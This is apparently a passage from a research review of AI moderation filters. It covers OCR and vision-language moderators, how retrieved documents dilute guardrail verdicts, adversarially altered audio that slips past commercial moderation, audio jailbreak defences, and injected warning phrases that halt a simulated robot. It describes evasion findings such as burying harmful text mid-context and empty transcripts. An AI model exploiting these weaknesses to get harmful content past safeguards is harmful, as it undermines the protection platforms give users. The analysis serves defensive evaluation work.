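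| Image generator | Flagged after OCR |
|---|---|
| FLUX | 91% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 76% |
| Infinity | 65% |
| DeepFloyd IF | 61% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 50% |

This resembles a substitution test, except that the prompt shows what the generator was supposed to write, which may differ from the text in the image. A word can be lost because the generator misspelled it or because OCR misread it. FLUX wrote the clearest text, and for its images the two kinds of error together caused a drop of 9 percentage points. Some words in the other generators' images may have been unreadable to people too, in which case the filter was right not to flag them. But Kumar and colleagues also show images in which a person can easily recognise the offensive word while the extracted text gets a toxicity score below 0.1.

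Two image classifiers designed to detect unsafe scenes such as nudity did worse than the chained filter for every generator. Neither used OCR. One flagged 6% to 16% of the images, and the other flagged 27% to 46%.

### Moderators that read the image directly

Many newer moderators are vision-language models with no separate OCR step. They take the image itself as input and interpret the words and the picture together, much as an audio language model can judge a recording without a transcript. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents one that accepts text, images, video and audio.

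*SingGuard* (2026), from the Chinese company Ant Group, compares its own moderators with more than ten other models on images from the Hateful Memes benchmark, without separate captions. F1 scores ranged from 0.65 for Llama Guard 3 Vision to 0.88 for GPT-5.1. The lower scores are poor, because a filter that flagged everything would score 0.66 on one of the benchmark's test sets, where 490 of 1,000 memes are hateful. The scores can't be compared with those from 2021, because F1 depends on the share of memes that are hateful, which was only 37% in the 2021 sample.

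In *KidsNanny*, Panchal, Talsaniya and colleagues (2026) compared two such moderators with their company's chained filter. This filter runs an image classifier, an object detector and OCR, then gives a language model the extracted text and the names of the detected objects, but not the image. The comparison used 44 images from a set of sexual and harmless pictures. Whether each of the 44 was safe depended mainly on the words in it.

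| | Unsafe images flagged, of 25 | Safe images flagged, of 19 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| KidsNanny, with OCR | 25 | 8 | 0.12 seconds |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 21 | 14 | 1.1 seconds |
| LlavaGuard | 14 | 7 | 4.1 seconds |

The chained filter caught the most unsafe images and was much faster. It had no misses in 25 images, but its true miss rate could still be as high as about 11%. The company's own staff chose the images and ran the test, and ShieldGemma 2's developers had said that harm arising from text inside an image was outside its scope. At least one of the reported figures for ShieldGemma 2 must also be wrong, because its recall on a larger group of images with text implies 93 misses, while its recall on the full set, which includes that group, implies only 44.

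KidsNanny's design also has a weakness that this test did not expose. The language model runs only if the image classifier flags the image as suspicious or OCR finds text. If OCR misses a threat written on an otherwise harmless photograph, the language model never checks the image.

A vision-language model can also receive OCR text with the image. *Detecting and Mitigating Hateful Content in Multimodal Memes with Vision-Language Models* (Van and Wu, 2025) tested this on 2,000 memes. The extra text raised accuracy from 62.2% to 64.2% for LLaVA and from 70.7% to 71.4% for Gemini Pro Vision. GPT-4o, the most accurate model without the extra text, fell from 76.9% to 72.9%, misclassifying 80 more memes. Van and Wu could not explain the drop, and on another 1,000 memes GPT-4o fell by only half a percentage point. These models are far behind current ones, but the results suggest that OCR text helps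 most when a model reads images poorly.

Some fairly recent models still misread text in images. Sakib and colleagues asked eight vision-language models to transcribe Bangla memes and scored the overlap with human transcriptions, with 100 as a perfect match. GPT-5.2 had the highest single-word overlap, at 43.8, and the weakest model scored 26.7. The scoring software's default settings may not suit Bangla script, so the exact numbers are uncertain. A moderation model that misreads a meme this way can make the same mistakes as OCR, and it leaves no transcript where a human reviewer could spot them.

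Reading the text more accurately would not prevent every miss. *FBHM* (2026) examined 50 hateful memes that vision-language models had missed. In 54% of them, hiding either the text or the picture corrected the verdict, which suggests that the models had trouble combining the two.

No published test appears to have given a current safety classifier both the correct text of an image and the OCR version, so the effect of OCR errors on today's filters is unknown. A platform could measure it by replacing the OCR output with the correct text for a few hundred images and comparing the filter's verdicts. For a moderation model that reads images directly, the platform could supply the correct transcription along with each image and see which verdicts improve and which get worse.

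## How does retrieved text change a safety classifier's verdict?

Unlike speech recognition and OCR, retrieval leaves the user's words intact. But it adds several background passages to the prompt, so a guardrail that receives the full prompt must find the user's request among them and classify only that request.

In the experiment introduced in the first section, She et al. collected 6,795 harmful questions from seven public benchmarks and searched English Wikipedia for the five passages that best matched each question. Their search program, BM25, ranks passages by the words they share with the question. Five guardrails then classified every question with and without its passages. Three were versions of Llama Guard, Meta's family of safety classifiers. The other two were OpenAI's general-purpose models GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, which received the same instructions as Llama Guard.

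### The push towards "safe"

Adding the passages flipped 10.9% of the verdicts on average, ranging from 3% to 24% across the guardrails. Of these flips, 72% went from right to wrong, and the false negative rate rose by 7.3 percentage points. Putting the two averages into the second section's formula gives a rise of only 4.8 points. The actual rise was larger mainly because Llama Guard 4 flipped most often and also had the largest share of flips from right to wrong, about 90%. This implies that its false negative rate rose by about 19 points.

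Guardrails were also unstable when checking answers. She and colleagues had eight language models answer the questions using the passages, and the guardrails judged each answer with and without the passages. Verdicts flipped in 8.4% of cases on average. Of the 150 flips the researchers checked by hand, 64% were errors, but the share ranged from 33% for Llama Guard 3 to 80% for Llama Guard 4. The passages may therefore have corrected more of Llama Guard 3's verdicts than they spoiled. GPT-oss-20B was the second most stable guardrail on questions but the least stable on answers.

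The researchers also tried 1,569 harmless questions from two collections designed to expose overcautious models. About 14% of the verdicts on these questions flipped, but only a third of the flips were errors. The rest corrected false positives, so the total number of false positives fell. The benefit would probably be smaller on a real platform, where most harmless questions don't look dangerous and rarely trigger a guardrail, which leaves few false positives to correct.

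With documents attached, the guardrails passed more questions, both harmful and harmless. She et al. conclude that harmless documents push verdicts towards "safe". They suggest that guardrails may associate encyclopaedic text with safe content, or may default to "safe" when the added complexity makes them uncertain. Either would have much the same effect as raising the threshold for flagging a question.

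The evidence for this shift comes from the tests on questions. On answers, the flips had no clear direction. The hand-checked sample of 200 flips, including another 50 on answers to harmless questions, contained 93 changes from "safe" to "unsafe" and 107 from "unsafe" to "safe". Of the 200 flips, 127 were errors, so even if all 107 changes to "safe" were wrong, at least 20 errors were new false alarms.

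### Which documents, and how many?

A single retrieved passage flipped many verdicts, and increasing the number to ten flipped only a few more. The researchers take this as a sign that length is unlikely to be the main cause. But for two of the guardrails, adding passages made flips on harmful questions more likely to turn a correct verdict into a wrong one. The share of flips that did so rose from 55% with one passage to 95% with ten for Llama Guard 4, and from 50% to 75% for Llama Guard 3. Longer prompts can therefore make a guardrail miss many more harmful questions even when the flip rate hardly changes. For example, if Llama Guard 4 had flipped 20% of its verdicts on harmful questions in both cases, its false negative rate would have risen by 2 percentage points with one passage and by 18 with ten.

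The relevance of the passages had a smaller effect. When the researchers replaced them with random Wikipedia passages, Llama Guard 3 and both GPT-oss models flipped fewer verdicts on harmful questions, while Llama Guard 4 flipped more and Llama Guard 2 slightly more. On answers, random passages reduced the flip rate by 1.4 to 2.6 points for every guardrail except GPT-oss-120B. Switching to Contriever, a search program that matches passages by meaning instead of shared words, lowered most flip rates, but many verdicts still flipped.

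The model that wrote the answer also affected how often verdicts flipped, but the effect varied between guardrails. Answers from Google's Gemma 7B produced the fewest flips in Llama Guard 2 and 4 and the most in GPT-oss-20B. A developer who changes the chatbot's model may therefore need to test the guardrail again, even if the guardrail and the documents stay the same.

### Dilution in longer prompts

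These experiments cover five guardrails and harmless documents from a single encyclopaedia. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested fifteen guardrails on much longer inputs, counting the strict and loose settings of two models separately. They placed a short harmful or harmless text among Wikipedia passages that some of the same guardrails had judged safe, and varied the total length from about 250 to 32,000 words. Average recall fell from 76% to 25% over that range. Llama Guard 4's recall had already fallen from 56% to 25% at about 1,000 words, which is probably close to the length of a question with five of She and colleagues' passages.

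Eleven of the fifteen guardrails also shifted towards "safe" on harmless texts, flagging fewer at 32,000 words than at 250. The other four appeared to flag more, but 6.5% to 40% of their replies at 32,000 words did not follow the required format, and Chen and colleagues counted those replies as errors.

To test whether length alone caused the problem, the researchers filled the same space with copies of the harmful text instead of Wikipedia text. Recall then fell only from 85% to 68%. Most of the loss in the main experiment therefore came from the harmful text making up a smaller share of the input.

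Measurements inside six of the guardrails support this finding. Language models assign weights, called attention, to the parts of their input. From the shortest inputs to the longest, attention on the harmful text fell to between a third and a fifth of its original level, and the score for "unsafe" fell relative to the score for "safe". Hiding the Wikipedia passages from the guardrails raised recall on long inputs from 48% to 70%. When the researchers kept only an equally short piece of random filler, recall fell to 24%, so shortening the input helps only if the harmful part is kept.

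Dilution is a more specific explanation than either of the causes that She and colleagues suggested. An association between encyclopaedias and safety cannot fully explain the drop in recall, because conversations, computer code and Chinese text also lowered it by 33 to 41 points. But dilution does little to explain why verdicts on harmless questions sometimes change to "unsafe", or why a guardrail's verdicts on answers change in both directions.

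The two studies seem to disagree about relevance overall, but their results for some guardrails are similar. Chen and colleagues found that passages on the same topic as the harmful text hurt recall slightly less than random ones, by 1.7 to 4.5 points on average, perhaps because they keep the guardrail sensitive to the risky subject. In both studies, random passages hurt Llama Guard 4 more than relevant ones did, while relevant passages did more harm to a GPT-oss model. The effect of relevance seems to vary by guardrail and to be smaller than the effect of the amount of added text.

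Position matters more than relevance in long prompts. Guardrails caught more harmful text at the beginning or end of the input than in the middle, and for user prompts the gap reached 31 points at 16,000 words. The prompts in She and colleagues' experiment ended with the question, where guardrails catch more than in the middle. A system that puts documents both before and after the user's question could miss more harmful questions.

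### Can a guardrail learn to ignore the documents?

She et al. tried to reduce flips by telling the guardrails that the prompt may contain retrieved passages and that they should judge only the user's request. The new instructions lowered the flip rate for three of the five guardrails on questions and for all five on answers. On questions, though, a larger share of the remaining flips were errors for four of the five, so a lower flip rate did not guarantee fewer misses.

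More reasoning also helped only a little. When GPT-oss-120B reasoned at length, its flip rate fell by about 0.5 percentage points on questions and 1.5 on answers. A smaller share of its flips on questions were errors, but it still missed more harmful questions with documents than without. In about 20% of cases, GPT-oss-20B reached its output limit while reasoning and never gave a verdict. Reasoning also makes each check slower and more expensive, a serious drawback for a filter that runs on every message.

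Splitting the input works better against dilution. Chen and colleagues divided long inputs into pieces of 64 to 512 words, ran the guardrail on each piece, and flagged the whole input if the guardrail flagged any piece. Across six guardrails, the average F1 score for harmful texts rose from 0.65 to 0.82. The false positive rate also rose, from 17% to 29%, because every piece is another chance for a false alarm. In a retrieval system, most of the pieces would come from the documents, so many of the false alarms would be about text the user never wrote. Another method increased the influence of the parts of the model that were best at locating harmful text. It raised F1 to 0.76 with little extra computation, but it requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial moderation service do not have.

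Giving the guardrail only the user's question avoids the flips altogether, although the guardrail then cannot detect anything harmful in the documents.

### Retrieval also changes the answers

Retrieval also changes what a chatbot writes, and therefore what a guardrail on its output has to check. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven language models, with and without five Wikipedia passages. Eight of the models gave unsafe answers much more often with the passages. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions without them and 9.2% with them.

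Harmful passages explain only part of the increase. For only 5.3% of the questions, two classifiers agreed that at least one of the five passages was harmful. The table shows how often six of the models gave unsafe answers, depending on what the search returned.

| Unsafe answers | No passages | Only harmless passages | At least one harmful passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3% | 7.8% | 26.1% |
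| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |

Harmful passages were much more likely to lead to unsafe answers, but they were so rare that 82% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers followed harmless ones. In some of these cases, the model put harmless information to a harmful use, such as turning a passage about police tracking vehicles by GPS into advice on evading pursuit. In others, it drew on its own knowledge despite instructions to use only the passages. An and colleagues suspect that safety training, which mostly uses questions without documents, carries over poorly to summarising sources.

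Gemma-7B was bad at using documents, which makes it look like an exception. In a separate test on harmless questions whose answers were in the passages, it refused 22% of the time, compared with less than 5% for every other model. It seems to have refused many harmful questions for the same reason.

Retrieval can make a chatbot give more unsafe answers and a guardrail miss a larger share of them, and the two effects multiply. Suppose a guardrail misses 20% of unsafe answers without documents in its input and 25% with them. Without retrieval, Llama-3-8B would give about 30 unsafe answers to 10,000 harmful questions, and 6 would get past the guardrail. With retrieval, it would give 920, and 230 would get past. If the miss rate had stayed at 20%, 184 would still get past, so about four-fifths of the increase in this example comes from the chatbot giving more unsafe answers.

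All the models in that study are now old, and a single classifier, Llama Guard 2, judged their answers. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) used three classifiers and took the majority verdict. It tested five open models on 346 harmful questions under four conditions: without documents, with a document containing the answer, with documents on the same topic that lacked the answer, and with random documents. Every model gave unsafe answers most often when the document contained the answer. In that condition, Ministral-3-8B, for instance, supplied the requested information for 91% of the questions, compared with 26% without documents.

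Documents on the same topic had a smaller and less consistent effect than An and colleagues' results would suggest. These documents made Qwen-2.5-7B's answers noticeably less safe and Phi-4's slightly less safe, while the other three models were about as safe as before or safer. Random documents made all five models safer, perhaps because the models found nothing relevant and declined to answer. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) attributed the loss of safety mainly to the mere presence of retrieved text, but the result for random documents suggests that this does not hold generally. Irrelevant text can also have opposite effects on chatbots and guardrails, leading a chatbot to refuse while lowering a guardrail's recall.

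Web pages that warn against a harmful act may not help either. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) found that such pages made AI agents more willing to assist with the act than they were with no page. Retrieved text can also make a model too cautious. In *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025), models refused some harmless questions when harmful text was mixed into the context. A guardrail that reads the same prompt could raise false alarms for the same reason. She and colleagues could not test this because their documents were harmless.

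### Filters that retrieve rules and past decisions

Some moderation systems deliberately retrieve rules or past decisions. When a platform changes its rules, these systems can follow the change as soon as their library is updated, while a trained classifier applies the old rules until someone retrains it. But a bad search result then changes the standard that the filter applies.

*Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CaseLaw, a system built at the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu. A language model first condenses each post, including text from OCR and speech recognition, into a short description that quotes the most suspicious phrases word for word. The system then finds the 16 most similar posts in a library of 40,000 past decisions and applies the most common label among those that are similar enough. If none is, the post goes to a human. An error in a transcript can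 therefore affect the verdict indirectly, by changing which past decisions the system counts.

The researchers tested the system on posts about conflict between men and women, before and after a policy change that altered the labels of 20% of them. A language model that kept receiving examples with the old labels caught 67.8% of the highest-risk posts before the change and 52.5% after it. Part of that fall may have occurred because the new policy was harder to apply, since the same model without examples also fell, from 50.7% to 46.2%. The outdated examples probably caused much of the rest. CaseLaw, with an updated library, fell from 90.1% to 83.8%.

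Retrieval can also vary when the library stays the same. When Lu and colleagues had a general-purpose model write the descriptions five times, the five most similar past decisions changed for 8% to 23% of posts, depending on the model and on whether the posts were safe. Overall precision and recall barely changed, though verdicts that flipped in opposite directions may have cancelled out. The specialised model that CaseLaw uses produced no such changes.

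A library made up mostly of violations can cause many false alarms. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave models ten examples of each type of violation from the social network Bluesky, along with ten safe posts. When the violations were chosen for their similarity to the post under review, the models flagged too many posts, often for rudeness. A fixed set of typical violations worked better, probably because even a harmless post resembles some violations, while the safe examples came from verified organisations and would rarely resemble an ordinary user's post. Detailed written rules improved results more consistently across models. For Google's Gemini 3.5, they did about as well as the typical examples, with F1 scores of 0.60 and 0.59.

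Including past decisions of both kinds does not always solve the problem. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tested two models, Jev and Laya, that read text and return a probability instead of a written reply. The models received each post with the five most similar posts, harmful or not, and their labels. The table includes AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful post scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Unlike accuracy, AUROC does not depend on the threshold.

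| | Accuracy without examples | Accuracy with examples | AUROC without examples | AUROC with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, offensive tweets | 69.7% | 74.0% | 0.789 | 0.816 |
| Laya, offensive tweets | 74.5% | 52.9% | 0.800 | 0.702 |
| Jev, Bluesky posts | 84.4% | 87.4% | 0.902 | 0.940 |
| Laya, Bluesky posts | 62.2% | 50.5% | 0.658 | 0.723 |

Laya's accuracy fell on both datasets, but for different reasons. On Bluesky posts, the examples helped it rank harmful posts above harmless ones, so a new threshold could recover the lost accuracy. On tweets, the examples made the ranking worse, which a new threshold cannot fix. Similarly, if harmless documents only shift ordinary guardrails' scores towards "safe", a lower threshold for prompts with documents would fix most of the resulting errors, but She and colleagues did not test this.

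A system can also use retrieval to decide which rules to consider. Mazzoni and Failla tried this on comments from Reddit, where each community writes its own rules. When Jev could choose from all of a community's rules, it identified the broken rule in 43.9% of violating comments. When it could choose only from rules that the retrieved comments had broken, that share fell to 28.7%. If none of the retrieved comments had broken a rule, "no rules broken" was the only option. Overall accuracy still rose, from 53.6% to 58.2%, because half the comments in the test broke no rule and the restriction made Jev more likely to pass them.

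In a separate test on the six communities with the most data, the restriction did no harm, and Jev found the right rule slightly more often with it. *CARO* (2026) makes the related point that moderation by retrieved examples can draw only on cases already in the database. Filters that choose their rules this way are therefore likely to be weakest in small communities and on new rules, which have few past violations to retrieve.

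## What does deliberately altered audio do to the error rates?

Background noise or a poor microphone can cause transcription errors by accident, but some people alter recordings on purpose to get them past a filter. Accidental noise affects recordings regardless of how well the filter copes with it, so an average error rate gives a fair idea of the damage. An adversary looks for an input that makes the weakest component fail, and can then use it repeatedly.

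Suppose a chained filter misses 2% of harmful clips in most conditions but 60% in a condition that affects one clip in a hundred. It would miss about 2.6% of harmful clips in ordinary traffic, but 60% of those from someone who can reproduce that condition at will.

Ordinary noise often does limited harm. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, background chatter as loud as the speaker lowered a Whisper-based chain's accuracy by only 0.5% to 4.2% on tasks unrelated to safety. In *AudioGuard*, Kang, Fang and Li (2026) mixed background noise into the test recordings for their audio guardrail, and its accuracy fell from 83.2% to 79.3%.

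A recogniser that copes well with such noise may still do badly on audio altered to mislead it. *Speech Robust Bench* (2024) tested recognisers on both. The nine English recognisers in its main comparison got 6% to 10% of words wrong on clean speech. Audio altered to cause as many errors as possible raised those rates by 31 to 89 percentage points. The recogniser with the smallest rise was the worst of the nine at handling ordinary difficulties like noise, echo and accents.

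Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) found in *Muting Whisper* that altered audio can make a speech recogniser return no transcript, which leaves a transcript-only filter with nothing to check. Platforms should therefore not treat an empty transcript as evidence that a recording is harmless.

### Tests of commercial moderation services

Wang and colleagues used metamorphic testing to measure how often altered recordings get past audio moderation. In a pilot study, they collected 2,000 clips from YouTube, WeChat, Bilibili and TikTok, and twenty annotators judged whether each clip was toxic and whether someone had altered it to avoid moderation. The researchers derived 14 metamorphic relations from the toxic altered clips, each describing an alteration that should not change the correct verdict. They then synthesised speech from harmful English and Chinese texts, altered it, and used it to test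 five commercial services and one academic model.

Their measure is the error-finding rate:

> error-finding rate = altered clips wrongly passed / altered clips tested

The error rate for the five services ranged from 16.7% to 51.1%. The paper's abstract presents these figures as the highest rates, but its results section presents them as averages. Averages fit the detailed results better, since some individual alterations had much higher rates. For the academic model, the abstract gives a rate of up to 45.7%, and the results section gives up to 49.3%.

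The altered clips were still recognisably harmful. Three annotators checked a sample of 2,000 and gave them average scores of 4.91 out of 5 for toxicity and 4.07 for resemblance to what real users do to avoid moderation. But all the speech was synthetic, so the error rates for real voices could be higher or lower.

### Why an error-finding rate is not a false negative rate

Wang and colleagues altered only clips that a system had flagged in their original form, so the error-finding rate leaves out harmful clips that the system missed unaltered. The five services flagged 886 of the 1,200 original clips and missed about 26%. An error-finding rate of 35% therefore does not mean that a service misses 35% of the harmful audio on a platform.

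It also describes a test in which every clip is altered, whereas on most platforms the share is presumably much smaller. If altered clips resemble the others, and an alteration never makes a filter catch a clip that it would otherwise have missed, then:

> false negative rate in use = miss rate on unaltered clips + (share of harmful clips altered × share flagged when unaltered × error-finding rate)

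Suppose a hypothetical filter misses 20% of unaltered harmful clips and has an error-finding rate of 35%, meaning that alteration makes it miss 35% of the harmful clips it would otherwise catch. It then misses 48% of altered harmful clips. Its overall false negative rate is about 20.6% if users alter 2% of harmful clips, and 34% if they alter half.

Even that last figure may be too low for a persistent adversary. An error-finding rate averages over alterations that the researchers chose, while an adversary can drop the ones that fail and try again. If each attempt independently had a 35% chance of success, five attempts would succeed at least once 88% of the time. The true figure would probably be lower, because attempts on the same clip are not independent: a filter that catches one version is more likely to catch the next. The adversary's chance of success still depends on how many attempts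 a platform allows, which the error-finding rate does not reflect.

### Does retraining make a filter robust?

Wang and colleagues retrained an openly available voice-safety model on some of their altered clips and tested it on others. According to their abstract, the error-finding rate fell to nearly 0% and the model kept its accuracy on the original test set. The detailed results are slightly less favourable. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages and test-set sizes.

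| Altered test clips | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful clips missed, of 600 | 354 | 40 |
| Harmless clips flagged, of 300 | 4 | 12 |

With a small amount of training data, the miss rate fell from 59% to 6.7%, while false alarms rose from about 1% to 4%. Part of that rise could be chance because there were so few harmless clips, but Wang and colleagues also mention a slight loss of accuracy on harmless audio.

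The training and test clips contained the same kinds of alteration, so the experiment shows only that the model learned to handle those kinds. To find out how it would do on a new kind, a tester would have to leave one kind out of the training data and test on it.

*AEGIS* (Liao, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence for audio language models on three collections of spoken requests designed to get unsafe answers. Without the defence, six models gave unsafe answers 17.9% of the time on average. With it, the rate fell to 0.4% when the training data included examples from the collection used in the test, and to 2.6% when it did not. The defence still prevented most unsafe answers to unfamiliar requests, but they were more than six times as common as when the training data included examples from the same collection.

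A held-out collection is still a fixed set of inputs. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which broke 12 well-known defences for language models, warns that testing only against fixed inputs makes a defence look stronger than it is. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) measured this effect in AI agents that work with text. Some defences that stopped nearly all attacks in a standard test let through up to 50% once the attacker could observe the results and adjust. Defences trained on example attacks also remained brittle against strategies the examples did not cover.

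According to *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (2026), existing programs that try to detect altered audio before transcription are also all vulnerable to an adversary who knows how they work. The paper's method runs a recogniser at several levels of numerical precision and treats disagreement between the transcripts as a sign that the audio was altered. The paper reports that combining this method with other defences disrupts attacks that adapt to them. Liao and colleagues did not test their defence against such attacks.

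### What defences cost in false alarms

A defence is hard to judge without its false positive rate. In *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested two defences on ten open audio language models, measuring how often each stopped attacks and how often it stopped harmless requests. The defences were VoiceShield, a guardrail that checks the audio before the model receives it, and a defensive prompt, an added instruction telling the model to be careful. They used 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in synthetic speech, and averaged the results over five kinds of attack.

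| | Unsafe answers under attack | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 24.5% | 17.1% |
| VoiceShield | 16.5% | 30.7% |
| Defensive prompt | 6.4% | 46.1% |

The defensive prompt prevented more than twice as many unsafe answers as the guardrail, but with it the models refused almost half of the harmless requests. How much this matters depends on how rare attacks are. If 100 of 100,000 requests were attacks, at these rates VoiceShield would prevent 8 unsafe answers and cause about 13,600 extra refusals. The harmless requests in this test seem to have been unusually difficult, since even undefended models refused one in six, so real traffic would produce far fewer extra refusals.

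VoiceShield had performed much better in its developers' own test, reported in *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (Ranjan, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), where it missed 7 of 300 malicious clips and flagged 1 of 647 harmless ones. Voice actors had recorded those clips in studios, and the harmless ones included everyday requests such as setting a timer. The malicious clips were mostly attempts to manipulate a voice system or extract passwords, whereas Feng and colleagues used a wider range of harmful requests. Both sets of results can be correct, but a 0.15% false positive rate on these harmless clips is weak evidence of how often VoiceShield would flag harmless questions on sensitive subjects.

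Audio language models can refuse harmless requests even without an added defence. *AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 3,000 recordings that seem harmful but are not, and found that unnecessary refusals were widespread. In some recordings, the background sounds show that alarming words are harmless. Tests of a defence should therefore compare the same model's refusal rates with and without it.

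Liao and colleagues propose a defence that intervenes selectively to limit false alarms. They found that when a model gives an unsafe answer, its middle layers often still contain information that distinguishes the request from a harmless one. A small classifier uses that information to calculate a risk score. If the score is above a threshold, added components in the later layers push the model towards refusing. When the training data included the test collection, the defence increased refusals of harmless requests by an average of 6.3 percentage points across the six models.

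They also compared it with other defences on one model, Qwen2-Audio. The letters stand for the three collections of harmful requests.

| Defence | Unsafe answers, A | Unsafe answers, B | Unsafe answers, C | Change in refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6% | 16.7% | 42.5% | – |
| Defensive prompt | 9.7% | 27.0% | 33.9% | +12.0 points |
| Transcribing the audio first | 12.2% | 31.1% | 3.2% | +1.4 points |
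| SARSteer, which pushes the model's internal signals towards refusal | 4.4% | 6.1% | 26.9% | +41.6 points |
| AEGIS, trained without the collection tested | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.0% | +5.3 points |

Transcribing the audio first removed most of the unsafe answers on one collection and nearly doubled them on another, so an average over all three collections would hide a serious failure. SARSteer reduced unsafe answers on every collection, but it raised the share of harmless requests that Qwen2-Audio refused from 36.8% to more than 75%. When Liao and colleagues removed their risk classifier and left the safety components on all the time, refusals increased by 21.9 points instead of 5.3, with almost no gain in safety. The classifier needs access to the model's internals, so customers of a closed commercial model cannot add it themselves.

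Retraining can also reduce accuracy on unaltered audio. *Training speech deepfake detectors against worst-case filters* (2026) measured this for programs that distinguish synthetic speech from real speech, using the equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where misses and false alarms are equally common). Training on audio chosen to be as difficult as possible cut the rate under attack from 14.0% to 6.9%. On unaltered audio, the rate rose by 1.1 to 3.8 percentage points, and the average of the two conditions did not clearly improve. Such training would be worthwhile for a service under constant attack, but it could make a service that rarely receives altered audio less accurate overall.

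### False alarms caused on purpose

An adversary may also want to cause a false alarm. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, studied this in a simulated home robot that receives images, instructions and a transcript of the sounds around it. They inserted short phrases that sounded like safety warnings into the transcript. Without a defence, the four models they tested stopped the robot in response to 9.6% to 40.4% of these phrases, compared with less than 0.5% of the time when there was no such phrase.

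A robot should stop when someone shouts a real warning, but the transcript alone does not show whether a warning is real. Steinberg and Gal conclude that the models stop needlessly because they follow instructions in general. Safety training does not seem to be the main cause, since removing it from one model left the stop rate almost unchanged, at 14.5% compared with 13.8%.

They then tried six sets of instructions meant to make the models more sceptical. On the five phrases that most often caused a stop, these lowered the average stop rate from 68% to between 9% and 58%. Some robots that no longer stopped still interrupted their tasks by pausing to acknowledge the warning or calling a person. With one set of instructions, one model stopped in 10% of trials but interrupted its task in 98%, which was 31.5 percentage points more often than without a phrase.

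When Steinberg and Gal told the models to treat all audio as unreliable, every model also began ignoring real danger, responding to less than 7% of genuine hazards. A test that counted only needless stops would have scored this as a success.

The researchers placed the phrases directly in the transcript, so the experiment does not include recognition errors, and they used no physical robot. They recommend identifying the speaker before the words reach the language model and leaving emergency stops to separate safety equipment, but they tested neither measure. Identifying the speaker could also create a new kind of error, in which the system ignores a stranger who is the first to notice a real hazard.

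## Should a filter judge the sound, the transcript or both?

A moderation filter that reads only transcripts cannot use the speaker's voice to interpret the words, like the simulated robot in Steinberg and Gal's experiment. A developer can avoid this by classifying the sound directly or by using the sound and the transcript together. Using both has usually given the best results so far, but the gains are often small and depend heavily on how researchers chose and labelled the recordings.

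### Three designs

A filter that judges the transcript is the chained filter of the earlier sections, in which a text classifier scores the recogniser's output. Developers can reuse classifiers trained on large collections of written abuse, and a moderator can read the words that led to a flag. But the recogniser omits most other voices and background sounds. In tests for *Almost Human, Except When It Matters*, Whisper's transcripts left out 35 of 36 second voices and 11 of 13 background events, such as a beeping medical monitor.

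In the direct design, a neural network called an encoder converts the sound into lists of numbers, one for each fraction of a second. A small classifier combines these lists into a score without transcribing any words. Tone, the speaker's apparent age and sounds such as gunfire can all affect the score. The design also needs little computation. Liu, Nandwana and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Multilingual Voice Toxicity Detection with Speech-Text Alignment*, chose it for the gaming platform Roblox partly because it skips the slow step of transcription. However, labelled recordings are scarce, and a moderator can check the filter's verdict only by listening.

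The two-path design runs a sound classifier and a transcript filter in parallel and combines their results with a rule. Each path can catch harm the other misses but can also raise its own false alarms.

An audio language model that judges a recording directly may still work much like a transcript filter. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* found that the literal transcript emerges inside speech language models, and that the models need this text-like information to do their tasks. A platform that adds an audio language model to its transcript filter may therefore get a less independent check than it expects. The speech language models also did better than chains of a speech recognizer and a text model on clean audio, but up to 7.6% worse when the noise was as loud as the speech.

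### Comparisons on the same recordings

Ghosh and colleagues made an early comparison in 2021, using about 20,000 English utterances, a quarter of them toxic. Their chained filters transcribed speech with wav2vec 2.0 and classified the text with BERT. Their direct filter was a smaller version of wav2vec 2.0 trained to classify the sound. The table shows macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes.

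| Classifier's input | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Human transcripts | 0.934 |
| Sound | 0.877 |
| Machine transcripts, best result | 0.744 |

The sound classifier avoided about 70% of the loss that machine transcripts caused, but the recognisers were poor by today's standards, with word error rates of 27% to 43%. With perfect transcripts, the text classifier beat the sound classifier by almost six points, so a text classifier paired with a modern recogniser might beat it too. Ghosh and colleagues also trained the text classifier on human transcripts but tested it on machine ones. Training it on machine transcripts might have recovered part of the loss without using the sound.

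They also reported that the direct classifier did best on harmless utterances with trigger words, with a macro-F1 of 0.540 against 0.484 for the best chain on machine transcripts. These scores are hard to interpret because, in a set with no toxic utterances, a single false alarm makes the F1 score for the toxic class zero, so macro-F1 cannot exceed 0.5. By the usual calculation, 0.540 would be impossible, and 0.484 would mean that the chain flagged only about 6% of the utterances, a much better result than it looks. The low scores of the classifiers trained on web comments do point to a real problem, because even the best of them, at 0.281, would have flagged about 61% of the harmless utterances.

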